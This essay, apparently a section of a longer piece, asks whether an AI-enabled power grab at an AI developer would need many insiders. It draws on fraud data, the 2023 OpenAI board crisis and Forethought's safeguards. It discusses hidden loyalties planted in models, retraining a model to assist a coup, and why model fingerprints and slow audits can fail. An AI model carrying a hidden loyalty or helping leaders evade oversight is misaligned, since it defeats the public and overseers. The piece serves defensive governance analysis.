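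Vague orders can also make dishonesty easier for the person giving them. In two experiments by Köbis and colleagues, about 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. Other participants delegated the reporting to a machine by choosing a setting between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", so they never had to tell it to lie. Only about 15% of them chose full accuracy. When people wrote instructions in words, however, the researchers found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. The chance to be vague apparently mattered more than whether the agent was a machine.

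An approver who becomes suspicious may have no clear rule to rely on. Forethought warns that giving a model a hidden loyalty might not be illegal in itself, so training AI systems to obey the law would not be enough to prevent it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, US prosecutors could try to use the main law against computer misuse, but nobody has tested whether it covers employees who corrupt a model through their legitimate access. Anthropic accepts a similar limit on its absolute rules for Claude. They apply mainly to flagrant cases, so Claude could still contribute to a harmful plan without knowing it.

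### Who appoints the approvers

Premise 1, that the rule makes the act impossible without k people, holds for a chief executive only if the chief executive can neither change the rule nor choose the people. In the recruitment calculation, the leader's chance of success rose from 2.7% with named approvers to 63% when the leader could keep asking other people. A leader who can quietly replace anyone who refuses is in nearly the same position as one who can keep asking, although a run of replacements might attract attention.

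Forethought recommends several safeguards that resemble the controls in banks and nuclear plants:

- Different human teams control different stages of a model's development, even after AI could run all of them.
- Several people review all the code.
- Projects that use a lot of computing power need more approvals.
- Staff record a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that they can tell if anyone has altered it.

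The recommendation about human teams matters most for the assumption that a power grab would need several people's cooperation. A developer that adopted it would keep people in the process partly because they can refuse. That could be expensive compared with replacing them, and a competitor without such a rule might move faster. The fingerprint costs much less but does less, because it can't reveal a hidden loyalty that was already in the model when staff recorded the fingerprint.

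Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it thinks they would still reduce the risk. Neither a company nor a government can change the terms of a contract between them on its own. Removing an established rule also takes effort and may annoy other powerful people who benefit from it. And some leaders might never plan a power grab but would take an easy opportunity for one.

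The point about opportunity fits the fraud record, in which many offenders exploited missing or weak controls, but it is less reassuring about a determined leader. The point about contracts is stronger, because the contracts give a veto to someone the chief executive does not employ. That protection fails if the government official with the veto is part of the plan.

Rules written into a model, like rules for staff, are weak if one person can rewrite them. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that it is too early to make Claude's constitution difficult to amend, since Anthropic will need to correct it as circumstances change. That seems right, but it means the model's refusal to help with a power grab is only as secure as the process for amending the document and retraining the model. Someone who could do both alone could retrain the model to help instead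 of having to persuade it.

Training AI systems to follow a committee's interpretation of the rules would not fully solve the problem because, as Forethought points out, the committee could then stage a coup itself. AI systems trained to defer to a court would go along with it if it suddenly claimed the powers of a government, whereas people today would probably ignore it.

### OpenAI's board crisis

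In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and staff helped to reverse the dismissal. The crisis is useful evidence about premise 2, that groups of willing insiders seldom form, even though it was not a power grab. It shows how employees of a leading AI developer behaved when their loyalties conflicted.

On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman from the board. Fortune (2024) reported that the board said only that it no longer had confidence in Altman's ability to lead, after a review found that he lacked candour with directors. The board named an interim chief executive and replaced her within 48 hours. Good Morning America (2024) reported that nearly all of the company's 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return.

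The signatories threatened to resign. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to join them, according to 9to5Mac (2024). Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal, and all but one of the directors lost their seats.

One reading supports the assumption that a power grab would need several people's cooperation. The board had the legal authority to choose a chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. Within days, hundreds of people publicly organized against the board. If employees can do that over a dismissal, they could presumably do it over an attempted coup, and they wouldn't need an approval rule to try.

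On the other, more worrying reading, the staff sided with the chief executive against the board, which was the check on him. A board that discovered a real plot might face the same revolt, particularly if it could not explain its reasons without revealing secrets or naming a source. A leader whose staff would follow him to another company doesn't have to recruit them one at a time, and the approvers inside the company may share that loyalty.

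Both readings can be true, because employees have the power to stop a leader but may choose to protect one. The letter is weak evidence of whether the staff would have helped with a power grab, since many may have thought only that the board was treating Altman unfairly and putting the company at risk. According to OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The board had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

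It is also hard to know how many of the nearly 800 signatories felt strongly, because their decisions to sign were not independent. As more colleagues sign, signing becomes safer and refusing becomes more awkward.

OpenAI (2023) announced that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would oversee the review, and they selected WilmerHale to conduct it. Taylor and Summers both belonged to the new board that took over when Altman returned under the settlement. This doesn't show that the review was biased, and its findings did not all favour one side, since it concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Still, it would have been more independent for an outside body with no part in the settlement to select the firm and oversee its work.

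Automation would weaken the threat of mass resignation, which decided the outcome in 2023. A company that lost all its staff then could have done little. If AI systems could do most of the staff's work, a mass resignation would harm the company much less, and control might go to whoever held the passwords and keys. That could help a board dismiss a chief executive over the objections of staff, or help a chief executive ignore both the board and the staff. Forethought therefore recommends that companies' AI systems refuse to help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders.

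### A plan that lasts weeks

Premise 3 is that organisations tend to catch colluding groups early. Even if that were true of fraud, catching a group within a year would be too late to stop a plan that succeeds in six weeks. Forethought expects that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, so planning and technical work that once took a team years might take weeks.

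The medians from the survey of fraud examiners give a sense of the problem. Suppose that a plot faces a constant chance of exposure, with half of all plots discovered within 12 months, as with frauds. The chance of exposing one within six weeks is:

1 − 0.5^(6/52) ≈ 0.08, or 8%

If the median time to discovery is six months, as it was for frauds exposed by surveillance or monitoring, the chance rises to about 15%. Neither figure is a forecast. An attempt to take over a country is much more conspicuous than a false invoice, and security staff at an AI developer may watch its systems more closely than most firms watch their accounts. But preparations made through orders that look lawful may be less conspicuous than a fraud, since no money goes missing.

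For a short plan, a control that blocks an action is therefore much more useful than one that records it for later audit. A compulsory delay can also help if someone independent uses the time to examine the request. At the 12-month rate, a further four-week delay raises the chance of exposure only from 8% to about 12%, so waiting for somebody to leak the plan is not enough.

Some power grabs could take years, because a hidden loyalty in a model is useful to a plotter only if it survives until important institutions depend on the model. Replacing accomplices with AI systems would help most with secrecy in these slow plots. If each person had a 2% chance of leaking the secret each year, a leader and ten accomplices would have about a 33% chance of keeping it for five years, while a leader who had told nobody would have about a 90% chance. But auditors would also have those five years to examine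 the model, and they might find evidence that doesn't depend on a human witness.

### What transfers from the record

The recorded cases mostly involve money, fairly junior staff and acts that the offender repeated until someone noticed. A power grab might be a single act by the developer's most senior staff. These cases are therefore more useful for showing how controls fail than for estimating how often a power grab would succeed.

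| Finding in the record | Does it apply to a power grab? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Between 8% and about 24% of cases involved a second insider | Hardly | Many offenders could act alone, and most wanted money |
| Managers in one study seldom had partners, and their frauds lasted longer | Probably | A chief executive has even more authority to command and explain |
| Offenders got past a second person by deception or override | Yes | Approval rules at AI developers have the same weak points |
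| Willingness to break rules clusters in teams | Probably | Staff share a leader and often a sense of mission |
| Frauds lasted about a year | Hardly | Each repeated theft gave investigators another chance |
| People who knew often failed to prevent the offence | Unclear | They would have more reason to speak, and perhaps more to fear |

A defender of the cooperation assumption can reply that fraud is the wrong comparison because it makes people look too compliant. A bystander to a fraud loses very little by keeping quiet, since the employer or its insurer bears the loss, whereas a bystander to a coup is one of its victims, along with everyone he knows. A share of the proceeds might tempt an accountant to sign a false invoice, but many people would not help end democracy for any amount of money. They could also expect public support if they spoke out. The experiment by Köbis and colleagues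 gives this reply a little support, because about half the human agents refused to cheat even when only a few cents were at stake.

But a political cause can also produce willing partners, as it did among Indira Gandhi's bodyguards. A leader is unlikely to call the plan a coup, and might instead say that a rival country is about to win the race for AI or that the government is too reckless to be trusted with the technology. Some of the staff may already believe this. Forethought adds that coups often succeed by seeming certain to succeed, which discourages people who would otherwise resist.

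The reply is convincing for people who understand what they are being asked to do, but much less so for people who see only one routine request. Showing approvers the whole plan might therefore do more good than adding another approver who sees only part of it. For example, a single independent office could receive every request for unrestricted access, reduced logging or a shortened review, and look for requests that make sense only together.

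Developers could also measure how their staff respond to improper orders from superiors. Forethought recommends realistic exercises in which a team tries to get unauthorised access to models and plant hidden loyalties. A board could extend these by authorising a senior executive to send staff unannounced test requests, like those an auditor might send to coworkers. Even if none of 30 employees complied, the true rate of compliance could still be nearly 10%. Employees would also be harder to fool after the first exercise.
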